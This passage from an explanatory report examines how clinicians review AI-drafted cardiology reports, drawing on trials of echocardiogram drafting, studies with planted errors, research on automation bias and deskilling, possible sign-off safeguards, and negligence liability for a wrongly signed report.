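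Some products in clinical use make many errors. Hundreds of American hospitals introduced a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later check on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors seeing one patient at a time could not have discovered this. DeepCORO-CLIP, which reads coronary angiograms, has a threshold at which about four in five of its positive results for single segments would be false. An experiment in which 30% of the advice is wrong would have a lower error rate than either program's positive results.

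No patient's treatment depended on the readers' answers in these experiments. That could have made the readers careless, or more willing to contradict the software because they wouldn't have to justify it later. The best evidence from actual patients is more favourable to AI. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would include many that readers had missed, were no more frequent with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76 under the standard system). Software omissions may well have misled some of those radiologists, but not often enough to cancel the benefit.

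None of these experiments used coronary angiograms. ECGs are a different cardiology test, and Kim's scans show arteries in a different organ. An operator can often check doubtful advice better than a radiologist can, by filming another view or passing a pressure wire. But the operator also has a patient on the table and less time to think, and a wrong decision may leave the patient with a stent for life. Experiments on mammograms cannot show which of these differences matters more.

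## Do clinicians catch the errors in a report that is already written?

In experiments, doctors who received wrong advice still had to give an answer of their own, whereas a cardiologist who opens a draft report finds an answer already written. A program's estimate of an 80% stenosis stays out of the report if the operator ignores it, but the same estimate in a draft becomes the cardiologist's finding if she overlooks it and signs.

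A draft also settles the order, the wording and what to leave out. Suppose an operator is opening a man's right coronary artery when its wall tears slightly, and she covers the tear with a second stent. The draft reads "Successful PCI of the right coronary artery with two stents. No immediate complications." The first sentence is true, and the second is a stock phrase that she has signed hundreds of times. She can sign this draft without explaining the second stent. If she had written the report herself, she would have had to explain it, and that would probably have reminded her of the tear.

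To notice the missing tear, she has to compare the text with everything that happened, instead of judging each sentence as she reads it. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, describes omissions as particularly hard to spot for this reason.

### AI ECHO INSIGHT: half of all drafts changed

A randomised trial in California tested how often cardiologists change draft reports on echocardiograms. David Ouyang and Keane Lee led the trial, AI ECHO INSIGHT, at the healthcare group Kaiser Permanente, and the team presented the results in November 2026. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting (AI INSIGHT)*, the team planned to include 1,200 patients who had already been scanned and divide them into three groups. AI wrote the first draft for one group, a sonographer (the technician who records the images)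 for another and a cardiologist for the third. A cardiologist who did not know the source of the draft then reviewed it and wrote the final report.

O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* that the reviewers made substantial changes to 50.6% of the AI drafts and 49.7% of the human ones. This met the trial's standard for showing that the AI drafts were about as good as the human ones. If each group reached its planned size of roughly 400, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points either way, so the AI drafts could have needed substantial changes anywhere from five points less often to seven points more often than the human ones.

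The 50% rate is less alarming than it sounds because one changed item was enough for a report to count. The trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), lists the items, which include the heart's pumping function, the size of its chambers and the severity of any leaking or narrowed valve. Rigved Tadwalkar, an outside cardiologist whom O'Sullivan interviewed, says there were 15 items and that changing the severity of a leaking valve by one grade counted as substantial. If reviewers were equally likely to change each item, and the changes were independent, a 50.6% chance of changing at least one would mean they changed each item in just under 5% of reports.

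The human figure of 49.7% combines sonographers and cardiologists. Tadwalkar says the AI did about as well as the sonographers but not as well as the cardiologists. He considers the sonographers the fairer comparison because they usually prepare the first draft in practice. He adds that the AI was better than people at judging pumping function but worse on pressures in the right side of the heart and on aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. An overall rate of changes gives each item the same weight, even though a draft that understates aortic stenosis could delay a valve replacement.

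Buzby (2026) reports in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* that the reviewers could not tell AI drafts from human ones. The similar results therefore can't be due to reviewers judging the software more leniently or more strictly. But cardiologists in a hospital usually know when software wrote the draft, and a blinded trial cannot measure whether knowing this makes them check it more or less carefully.

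### What the share of edited drafts can hide

The registry entry defines accuracy as the share of reports in which the final version does not differ substantially from the draft. The cardiologist who wrote the final version had already seen the draft. Suppose a patient has severe aortic stenosis, the draft calls it moderate, and the measurements are close to the dividing line. A reviewer who would have written "severe" on her own finds "moderate" reasonable and leaves it. The trial then counts the draft as accurate, so anchoring on a wrong draft raises the measured accuracy.

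For a single item, such as the grade of a valve, let q be the share of drafts with a wrong grade and c the share of these that the reviewer changes. Let f be the share of correct drafts that the reviewer changes anyway. The share of drafts changed is then:

qc + (1 − q)f

Even if f is zero, very different situations can lead to the same result.

| Wrong grades in 100 drafts | Share the reviewer catches | Drafts changed | Wrong grades signed |
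|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | Half | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | A quarter | 10 | 30 |

The registry's definition would give an accuracy of 90% in all three rows.

In reality f is not zero, because experts disagree about borderline grades and a reviewer will sometimes change a defensible one. Since the human groups together had a rate of 49.7%, and the sonographers did about as well as the AI, reviewers must have substantially changed many drafts by their cardiologist colleagues too. Some changes probably corrected mistakes, while others replaced one reasonable opinion with another.

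The same difficulty affects an earlier blinded trial, also with Ouyang as senior author, on measurements of the heart's pumping function in 3,495 echocardiograms. Cardiologists corrected 16.8% of the AI's assessments and 27.2% of the sonographers', according to Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiologists find AI to be more accurate than sonographers at interpreting echocardiograms*. The headline is probably right, but the correction rates don't prove it, because the cardiologists may have missed more of the AI's errors. If the AI and the sonographers made equally many errors, and the cardiologists changed only wrong values, they must have missed at least 38% of the AI's errors. That could happen if the AI's errors were smaller or more believable. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

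AI ECHO INSIGHT also compared the final reports with the reports cardiologists wrote when the patients were first scanned. Reports that began as AI drafts agreed more closely with the earlier reports. This is a better test, because the earlier cardiologists had not seen the drafts. Tadwalkar objects that nobody knows whether the earlier reports were right. The registry also lists a comparison with a consensus of the finalised reports, but each of those began with a draft, so the consensus could repeat an error that several reviewers had accepted.

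The most direct way to find out how many errors reviewers miss is to put known errors into the drafts.

### Errors planted in drafted messages

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 invented patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained.

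Of the 20 physicians, between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, and between 13 and 15 failed to address its error adequately, according to Epocrates. Only one physician avoided sending any reply with an error in it, Medical Economics reports. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

Together, these figures show that an edit is weak evidence that a physician caught the error. If seven to nine physicians sent a faulty draft untouched and 13 to 15 left the error in, then between four and eight must have edited the draft without fixing the error, perhaps to soften the tone or add a greeting. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of checking would have overestimated how many errors these physicians caught. AI ECHO INSIGHT avoided part of this problem by counting only changes to medically important items. But its results still count a draft as changed when the reviewer corrects the grade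 of one valve and overlooks an error in another.

The physicians dealt adequately with each error only 25–35% of the time. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review did much better, cutting the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The type of error may explain much of the difference. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a language model's mistakes tend to read smoothly. An operator would probably notice "left main sick tea percent" at once but find an incorrect "left main normal" much harder to catch.

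Biro's experiment differs from work in a cath lab in several ways. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians had never met them and a bad reply could hurt nobody. The errors were in medical advice, not in an account of a procedure. The results also do not show how many mistakes the same physicians would have made if they had written the replies themselves. But they do show that a doctor can read and take responsibility for a text that fits on one screen, much shorter than a cath report, and still leave a serious error in it.

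### Correct advice that cardiologists ignored

Cardiologists can also make the opposite mistake and reject software that is right. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, asked five cardiologists at a hospital in Arkansas to report on 200 echocardiograms. An expert panel had found severe aortic stenosis in 100 of them. Each cardiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with a program called EchoSolv AS. The program uses the measurements, not the images, to estimate how likely the patient is to have severe disease.

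EchoSolv AS flagged all 100 severe cases. Working alone, the cardiologists missed severe cases in 20.6% of readings (about 103 of 500). With the correct warning, they still missed 16.2% (about 81). The main measure, the probability of rating a random severe case above a random non-severe one, rose from 0.865 to 0.883. Both improvements were small enough to be due to chance.

About 75 of the 81 remaining misses, calculated from the paper's percentages, were in low-gradient disease. A narrowed valve normally causes a large pressure difference (the gradient) between its two sides. If the heart pumps little blood, the gradient can be modest even though the valve is severely narrowed, so the disease looks milder than it is.

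These readings count as under-reliance, but the cardiologists had reasons to hesitate. None of them had used EchoSolv AS before. It also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases, so a cardiologist who wrote "severe" whenever it flagged a case would have overstated the severity of those 18. Its perfect record on severe cases was partly a result of the test design, because it automatically applies the guideline thresholds, including a valve area of 1.0 cm² or less, and the team used that same threshold to define low-gradient severe disease. In an earlier American test, it had detected 82.2% of severe cases.

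A cardiologist can also act on a warning by ordering another test instead of writing "severe". This is sensible because an echocardiogram alone sometimes cannot distinguish a truly narrowed valve from one that opens poorly because the heart is weak. The cardiologists' decisions about whom to refer for further investigation did improve with the software, from 0.787 to 0.823 on the same scale, and this change was unlikely to be due to chance. Counting every unchanged diagnosis as an ignored warning would therefore exaggerate how much they under-relied on the software.

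Playford and colleagues offer weak evidence for their suggestion that experienced cardiologists have firm reporting habits that the software did not change. The link with experience was not statistically significant, and much of the argument depends on one cardiologist, more than five years past board certification, whose diagnoses did not improve. After seeing the results, the team excluded this person, and the improvement in the other four became significant. Removing the reader who benefited least will almost always make a tool look better. Echo IQ, which makes the software, sponsored the study, and an Echo IQ employee helped design it.

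In this study the warning appeared beside the scan and the cardiologist wrote the diagnosis, so her own diagnosis stood if she did nothing about the warning. If the program had put "severe aortic stenosis" into a draft report, doing nothing would have left the program's diagnosis in place. Fewer than 81 severe cases would then probably have gone unreported, but more of the 18 moderate cases might have been reported as severe. Reluctance to change things can therefore lead the same person, using the same software, to rely too little on advice and too much on a draft. This is a prediction, because no group in the trial received such a draft.

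### How much time does a draft save?

Cardiologists in AI ECHO INSIGHT took an average of 4.6 minutes to finalise an AI draft, compared with 8.5 minutes for a report without AI. Tadwalkar calls this comparison misleading, because the 8.5 minutes is an estimate for writing a report from scratch. Cardiologists took 282 seconds to review a sonographer's draft and 274 to review an AI draft. Over 20 reports, the AI would save a cardiologist 78 minutes compared with writing from scratch, but less than three minutes compared with reviewing sonographers' drafts.

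The right comparison for an AI draft depends on how a cath lab's operators write reports now. If an operator dictates the whole report, a draft could save her several minutes. If she already edits text generated from a diagram of the arteries, a language model may save her very little time, and she would be less familiar with its errors than with those of her current system.

A shorter review can also mean less checking. In the aortic stenosis trial, average reading time fell from 5.97 to 4.53 minutes with the software, although the cardiologists often ignored its advice. They may have felt reassured when the software agreed with them and stopped looking sooner. Practice could also explain part of the reduction, because each cardiologist did their first 100 readings without the software.

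A study of AI-drafted replies to patients suggests that time savings in a trial may not last in routine work. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* describes the study, at Columbia University's medical centre. Replies went out 29.5% faster when clinicians used the AI draft, but the average response time rose by 8.6% after the tool was introduced. Clinicians probably used drafts mainly for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. They also had to read the drafts they discarded.

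Clinicians used only 19.4% of the drafts in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which covers 75 health professionals at another New York health system. The software wrote a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no answer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot projects edited nearly every draft they used, and that measured time savings were inconsistent even though many clinicians felt less burdened. Errors also add to the work, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which draws on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors.

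A doctor who dislikes a drafted message can replace it with two lines of her own, but a catheterisation report has to be complete, so rejecting the draft means several minutes of writing while the next patient waits. Operators would therefore probably use far more than 19.4% of their drafts, including some they would discard if starting again were easier.

### Is the operator better protected?

The reviewers in these studies had no memory of the events in the draft. The Kaiser cardiologists worked from old scans, and Biro's physicians replied to fictional patients. An operator usually reviews a report on a procedure she performed herself, perhaps an hour earlier. None of these studies tested that situation, so we can only infer how much her memory helps her catch errors.

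An operator's memory of the procedure should help most with events that surprised or worried her. The operator who tore the right coronary artery had to stop, decide what to do and place a second stent, so she has a good chance of noticing that "No immediate complications" is wrong. A colleague who saw only the final film, with the artery open and two stents in place, might have no reason to doubt the sentence.

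Memory is less useful for routine details. Few people could recall an hour later whether they had used 140 or 190 ml of contrast dye, or which of two similar balloons went in first. An operator who remembers a narrowing as "about 70%" may accept a draft that gives 80%, because both fit her memory. If software calculated an FFR of 0.86 when the true value was 0.76, she will remember 0.86, so comparing the draft with her memory won't reveal the error.

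Drafts made from dictation have a similar weakness. If a clinician forgot to mention a narrowing when she dictated, she may forget it again when she reads the draft, because she is checking the draft against the same memory that produced it.

Treating several patients in a day makes this worse. Suppose an operator places stents in the LAD of two patients in one morning, in the proximal part for the first and the middle part for the second. If the second patient's draft wrongly says "proximal", the sentence feels familiar because she remembers placing a stent there that morning, though in the other patient. A reviewer with no memory of the day might be more inclined to look at the film.

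Signing at once would reduce the confusion, and the American College of Cardiology's 2014 statement calls for a final report within minutes. But in those minutes staff are also bringing in the next patient and a family is waiting for news. If the operator leaves the reports until evening, she has more time for each one but remembers less about the procedure. After an emergency procedure at three in the morning, she has to choose between reading the draft while exhausted and reading it after a few hours' sleep, when her memory of the details is fading. Having performed the procedure may also make her overconfident, so that she skims the draft, assuming she would notice any error.

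All of this assumes that the person who signs the report also performed the procedure. But a trainee may perform much of it while a senior cardiologist supervises, or an operator may go off duty and leave a draft for a colleague. The colleague has no memory of the procedure and is in a weaker position than the Kaiser reviewers, who could check nearly every statement against the scan. If the draft omits something that the film does not show, she would have to call the operator to find out, and she has no reason to call if the draft seems complete.

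## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance?

An operator's memory of the procedure only partly protects against errors in an AI-drafted report. Hospitals can add safeguards before and after the operator signs it. Most tests of these safeguards come from mammography, flight simulators and colonoscopy, and they measured whether people followed wrong advice or kept their skills, not whether they signed incorrect reports.

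### Recording one's own reading first

The operator can record her own assessment before she sees the software's. For example, she types "60%, would not treat" before the program shows its estimate of 80%. In theory, the software can't anchor a judgement she has already made.

In a 2026 study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and a team in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations. Without telling them, the team shifted 30% of the AI software's ratings by one category, making them wrong but still believable. In half of the readings of these altered cases, the radiologist saw the rating before deciding. In the other half, the radiologist saw it after giving a first answer.

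The radiologists followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when it came first, and gave up a correct first answer in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when it came second. The margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points either way, so the order had no detectable effect. The two measures also differ slightly, because the first can include readers who would have chosen the wrong category unaided, while the second covers only readers whose first answer was right.

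Pesapane's team still recommends an unaided first reading, with a written record of it. That makes sense if someone uses the record. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms alone, then reassessed them with AI and gave reasons for any change. Their reasons for changing the category were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. Nobody could distinguish these cases without the first reading.

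A cath lab can go further, because it has a pressure wire to settle disagreements. Let a be the share of narrowings on which the operator's decision to treat matches the wire, and s the share on which the software's does. If their errors are independent, they disagree on this share of narrowings:

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s

The cardiologists in Grib and colleagues' study matched the pressure wire 88% of the time and FFRangio matched it 92% of the time, though on different narrowings. If their errors were independent, operator and software would disagree on about 18% of narrowings and both be wrong on about 1%. Requiring operators to record their decision first, then use the wire if the software disagrees, would therefore cut errors from 8% with software alone to about 1%, with the wire used on about 18% of narrowings. The real gain would be smaller, because a film with overlapping vessels tends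 to mislead both. The rule also fails if the operator enters a careless first answer because she knows the software will give its own.

### Heatmaps and other explanations

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's answer. In the last round of the Milan study, readers saw one beside each rating, and they followed wrong advice about half as often (17.8% of the time when the advice came first and 17.2% when it came second). The least experienced readers improved most when the advice came first, from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced pair still went wrong in about one altered case in six.

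The true effect is probably smaller than the drop from 36.1% to 17.8%. In the team's adjusted analysis, the odds of following advice that came first were 0.56 times as high with heatmaps as without, which would bring 36.1% down to about 24%. The heatmap round also always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same 200 examinations for the third time. The researchers had altered the rating, while the heatmap presumably still came from the original model, so a reader could notice that the two did not match. When a real program makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may fit the wrong answer.

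Pictures of the test screen published by RSNA show that Dratsch's radiologists also had heatmaps. The inexperienced ones still rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so the heatmaps may have helped a little, done nothing or made matters worse. But the system was fictitious, so no working model produced an independent heatmap that could expose a false suggestion. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

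A heatmap can even increase over-reliance. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes confirmation bias, in which a radiologist looks for evidence that supports the AI's suggestion, and a heatmap shows her where to find it. Sánchez adds that such explanations are approximations calculated after the AI has produced its answer. A small change in the image can alter them, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer.

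*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, however, reports better results in a test with four radiologists and 200 cropped images of suspicious findings. The radiologists first read the images twice without help, six weeks apart, so the researchers could measure how much unaided answers change, which few of these studies do.

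Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* offers a sensible way to reconcile such results. Explanations help mainly when checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when users have a reason to check. An outline of the artery drawn on the film meets the first condition, since an operator can see within seconds whether it follows the edge of the dye. One of CARDEA's boxes also meets it, if the box is in the right place. A paragraph on why the calculated FFR is 0.79 does not meet it, because the operator would have to redo the flow calculation to find an error in it.

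### Confidence scores

Dratsch suggested showing users how likely each output is to be right, but his experiment did not test this. For a software FFR, this probability is simple to calculate if the size of the typical error is known. With a standard deviation of 0.05, and ignoring that some values are more common than others, a reading of 0.79 means about a 58% chance that the true value is 0.80 or below, and a reading of 0.70 means about 98%. An operator who sees only "0.79" may treat it as a result, but seeing "58%" would show her that the reading is very weak evidence that the true value is 0.80 or below.

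A lab could use the wire whenever the reading falls between 0.75 and 0.85, where the software's certainty is below 84%. About a third of the narrowings in Westra and colleagues' study had an FFR in that range, so this rule would require more wires than the disagreement rule, but nobody would have to record anything first.

The confidence score can be wrong. If the true error is 0.10, as the repeated QFR readings from FAVOR III Europe suggest, a reading of 0.70 should have a confidence score of 84% instead of 98%. A manufacturer that calculated its scores from carefully analysed films would overstate confidence for films from a busy morning. Each hospital would have to check the scores against its own wire measurements, so it would need to keep using wires.

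Low scores can also mislead readers. They may have reassured Taib's readers about a healthy mammogram, but the same reassurance would do harm if the patient had cancer. According to AuntMinnie, Taib's team advises setting the software's threshold so that it misses as few cancers as possible. That reduces omissions but produces more false alarms, which Kim's inexperienced readers were vulnerable to.

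### Links and blank fields in a draft report

A draft report could link every sentence to its source. Clicking "60% stenosis of the left main" would open the frame of film, and clicking "FFR 0.76" would open the pressure recording. Clinicians could then check a wrong number quickly and spot an invented one, because it would have no source to link to. Sánchez cites a review that favours answers tied to identified sources over prose explanations, but the review covered language models for patients with chronic disease, not procedural reports.

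Links protect less well against omissions. If the draft never mentions a narrowing in the circumflex, the clinician has no sentence to click on. A program could list the log entries that the draft leaves out, such as a balloon or a drug, but it would miss a narrowing that nobody logged.

The operator who tore a right coronary artery and covered the tear with a second stent had a draft report that said "No immediate complications." Software that highlighted unsupported sentences would highlight this one, since a log rarely records that nothing happened. It would also highlight the same sentence in every uneventful case, and after a few weeks she would probably stop noticing the highlighting.

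Leaving some fields blank might work better than pre-filling them. The software could draft everything except the complications, the left main, the treated segment and the reason for each stent, and prevent the operator from signing until those fields are filled in. The operator would then have to recall the procedure instead of recognising a familiar phrase. A field left untouched would be a gap in the report rather than a false statement. At ten seconds each, the four fields would take less than a minute.

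Designers call this cognitive forcing, because the system makes people think before they can accept an answer. Nobody seems to have tested it on cath reports. If "none" is one click away, clicking it becomes as automatic as signing the stock phrase was. The draft also stops saving time if it leaves 30 fields blank, so the list has to stay short and can cover only the errors that would do the most harm.

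### Training and accountability

General training in AI did not stop the physicians in Pakistan from accepting flawed advice from a language model. Warnings may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

Training on a product's known faults seems more promising, because people then know where to look for errors. Operators who use QFR could learn that it classed circumflex narrowings as significant more than twice as often as the wire did. Pesapane's team proposes such training, built around cases where the reader and the AI disagreed. It is untested, and each software update could make it out of date.

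Experiments on telling people that they will answer for their mistakes go back further. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 with students who used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias than the others. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students who had to tell friend from foe in simulated combat. Students made more mistakes with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, unless the researchers held them accountable.

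The instruction had no significant effect on professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

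Operators are more like the pilots than the students, because they already know that they sign the report and that a court may read it. A reminder on the sign-off screen would be easy to add but would probably change little. Fear of blame can even increase over-reliance, as two radiologists in Kim's study felt obliged to follow up whatever the software had marked.

Requiring doctors to justify their decisions may reduce over-reliance more than general warnings do. Sánchez cites the ethicist Daniel Sokol's advice that doctors should be able to give, and should record, a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation other than that the software produced it. "Stented because software FFR was 0.79" would not meet this standard, but "Software FFR 0.79, outline checked in two views, pain on exertion despite two drugs" would. Writing the longer note takes perhaps 15 seconds and, unlike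 a general warning, forces the doctor to make a check.

### Checking reports after sign-off

Hospitals can easily count how many drafts operators sign without editing, but a low edit rate can mean either good drafts or poor review, the same problem as in AI ECHO INSIGHT. Sánchez, writing about how often clinicians override software, adds that an override rate near zero can also reflect simple cases or a workflow that leaves no opportunity to disagree. A high override rate can mean that clinicians are tired of alerts rather than vigilant.

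Tracking edits and signing times is more useful for choosing which reports to examine. A two-page report on a complicated PCI that the operator signed unedited after six seconds is worth reviewing. But if operators learn that the hospital counts edits, they can make trivial changes, such as altering a comma, to avoid scrutiny. Even without that incentive, some of the physicians who reviewed drafted messages in Biro and colleagues' study edited a faulty draft and left the error in.

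To measure how many errors get through, a second reader has to check a random sample of signed reports. She should grade the film before seeing the signed report, or she will anchor on it, and she needs the procedure log for events that the film doesn't show. If she checks 100 reports and finds no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 60 reports a year in a lab with 2,000 annual procedures. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 reports with no serious error, which is 50 hours of a cardiologist's time at ten minutes each.

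Software can check parts of every report by comparing the FFR in the text with the value stored by the pressure system, and the stents in the text with the bar codes that staff scanned. Knapik's finding that physicians' reports sometimes contradicted the log suggests that these checks would catch errors whether a physician or an AI wrote the draft. They would miss a stent reported in the wrong artery if the stock system records only that someone opened the package, and they would miss a wrong FFR estimate that was copied correctly into the draft.

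Some software faults become visible only when results from many patients are compared. No single operator would notice that a program overestimates disease in one artery by a few points, or that it started doing so after an update. A monthly comparison of software FFR with wire FFR for each artery could reveal the error.

### Do reviewers keep the skill?

Most of these safeguards depend on the reviewer being able to recognise an error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents chose the right management in 84.0% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell among residents early in their training but stayed about the same among advanced residents. If years of working with software weaken the skill that protected the advanced group, human review will protect patients less over time.

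The best-known evidence that clinicians can lose skill after working with AI is a Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. After four centres introduced AI software, the share of patients in whom specialists found at least one adenoma without its help fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same specialists worked both with and without it. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times their earlier level. All 19 specialists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

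Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of similar length. Busier specialists may have inspected each bowel faster, but the team had no data on inspection time. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could have happened by chance alone. The number of advanced growths per patient did not change.

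Another result in the paper also suggests that loss of skill isn't the whole explanation. Even with the software on, the same centres found growths in 25.3% of patients during the second period, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues interpret this as a sign that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit, because their control groups had already lost skill. But a busier clinic or a different mix of patients would also have lowered the second-period rates, both with and without the software.

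Two later studies found no loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one centre over three years. Detection without AI did not fall, and it improved among specialists who were already good at it at the start. The research team included developers of the software. The editorial contrasts this result with a decline in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but that description is wrong because all the Polish specialists were highly experienced.

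The other study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. It is stronger because the researchers planned it in advance and later took the software away.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
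| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The percentages are the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm. After the software was removed, the experienced group's odds of finding one were 0.93 times their original level, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. This range rules out a loss as large as the Polish estimate but not a smaller one. The inexperienced group's detection rate stayed above its starting level, but three of its doctors, who all started with below-average rates, did few colonoscopies in the last phase. Adjusting for differences between the doctors removed nearly all of the gain.

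The two results may be compatible. The Norwegian measure excludes growths under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish specialists stopped finding. The software also didn't help the experienced Norwegians while it was on, so perhaps they had never relied on it.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some apparent loss of skill is "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the machine does well and turn their attention elsewhere. They consider this dangerous only when the machine fails and nobody can take over. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

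Cath labs have an unusually good way to test clinicians' unaided judgement. Before inserting the pressure wire, an operator can record whether she would treat a narrowing, then compare her answer with the wire's measurement. A score of 88% across 100 narrowings has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a slow decline would take years to detect in one person, though less time across a department. Report writing has no such test. A trainee who has only ever corrected drafts may not know what a good account of a difficult procedure should contain, even though she will later have to review such reports.

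### A sign-off sequence

A lab could combine the safeguards in this order.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The operator records her own grade and whether she would treat, before the software's figure appears. | Tested on mammograms. The order alone made no clear difference. |
| 2. The software shows its figure with the artery's outline and a margin of error. If it disagrees with her or is borderline, she uses the wire. | Heatmaps reduced errors in one mammography study. The rule for using the wire is untested. |
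| 3. After the procedure, and before the draft opens, she fills in the complications, the left main, the treated segment and the reason for each stent. | Untested in cath labs. |
| 4. The draft opens with links to the film and the log, and the software flags any number that differs from the stored pressure or device data. | Untested as a safeguard for drafted cath reports. |
| 5. She deals with the flags, reads the whole text and records why she accepted or rejected any disputed figure. | Proposed by Sokol, untested. |
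| 6. She signs. A colleague later grades a random sample of cases before seeing the signed reports. | A standard way to measure errors, but untested as a way to reduce over-reliance on drafts. |

For the woman with the torn artery, step 3 matters most because the clinician answers a question about complications before reading a draft that lists none. For a wrong software FFR, step 2 matters most because by the time anyone opens the draft, the stent is already in or the patient has gone home without one. A lab without time for the whole sequence could begin with step 3 and the automatic comparison in step 4, which together should add only a minute or two per case. Step 1 is worth doing only where a disagreement leads to further action, such as using a pressure wire.

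## Who is liable when a signed report is wrong?

Suppose every safeguard fails and the operator signs the 71-year-old man's draft report, which lists a 60% left main stenosis as normal. His family doctor sees no reason to consult a surgeon and treats the chest pain with tablets. Eight months later the man dies of a heart attack, and his daughter asks who is responsible.

A patient harmed by a wrong report could sue the operator, the hospital and the company that made the drafting software. To win against the operator or the hospital, she generally has to show that somebody was careless. Whether she also has to show this about the company depends on where she lives, and this is the main difference between American and European law.

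### What the family has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and harm. The operator owed the man a duty of care because he was her patient. She breached it if her work fell below the standard of a reasonably careful cardiologist. The breach must have caused harm that a court can compensate.

By signing the report, the operator adopts the text as her own account of what she found and did, and other doctors will rely on it. She can't blame the software that wrote the sentence, just as she couldn't blame a typist. But her signature doesn't prove that she was careless, so the daughter still has to show that a careful cardiologist would have noticed the error. That should be easy here, because the operator had seen the stenosis and mentioned it to staff an hour before the draft appeared. The daughter could also argue that a careful operator would have told the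 patient and called a surgeon herself, whatever the report said.

Causation is harder to prove. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of similar patients die within eight months if nobody treats the left main artery, and 6% die if a surgeon does. If r is the risk with the error and r₀ the risk without it, the probability that the error caused a particular death is roughly:

(r − r₀) / r

Here that is 4/10, or 40%. Civil courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not, so the claim could fail even though the error raised the man's risk of death by two-thirds. Some American states allow damages for a lost chance of survival, which would help the daughter.

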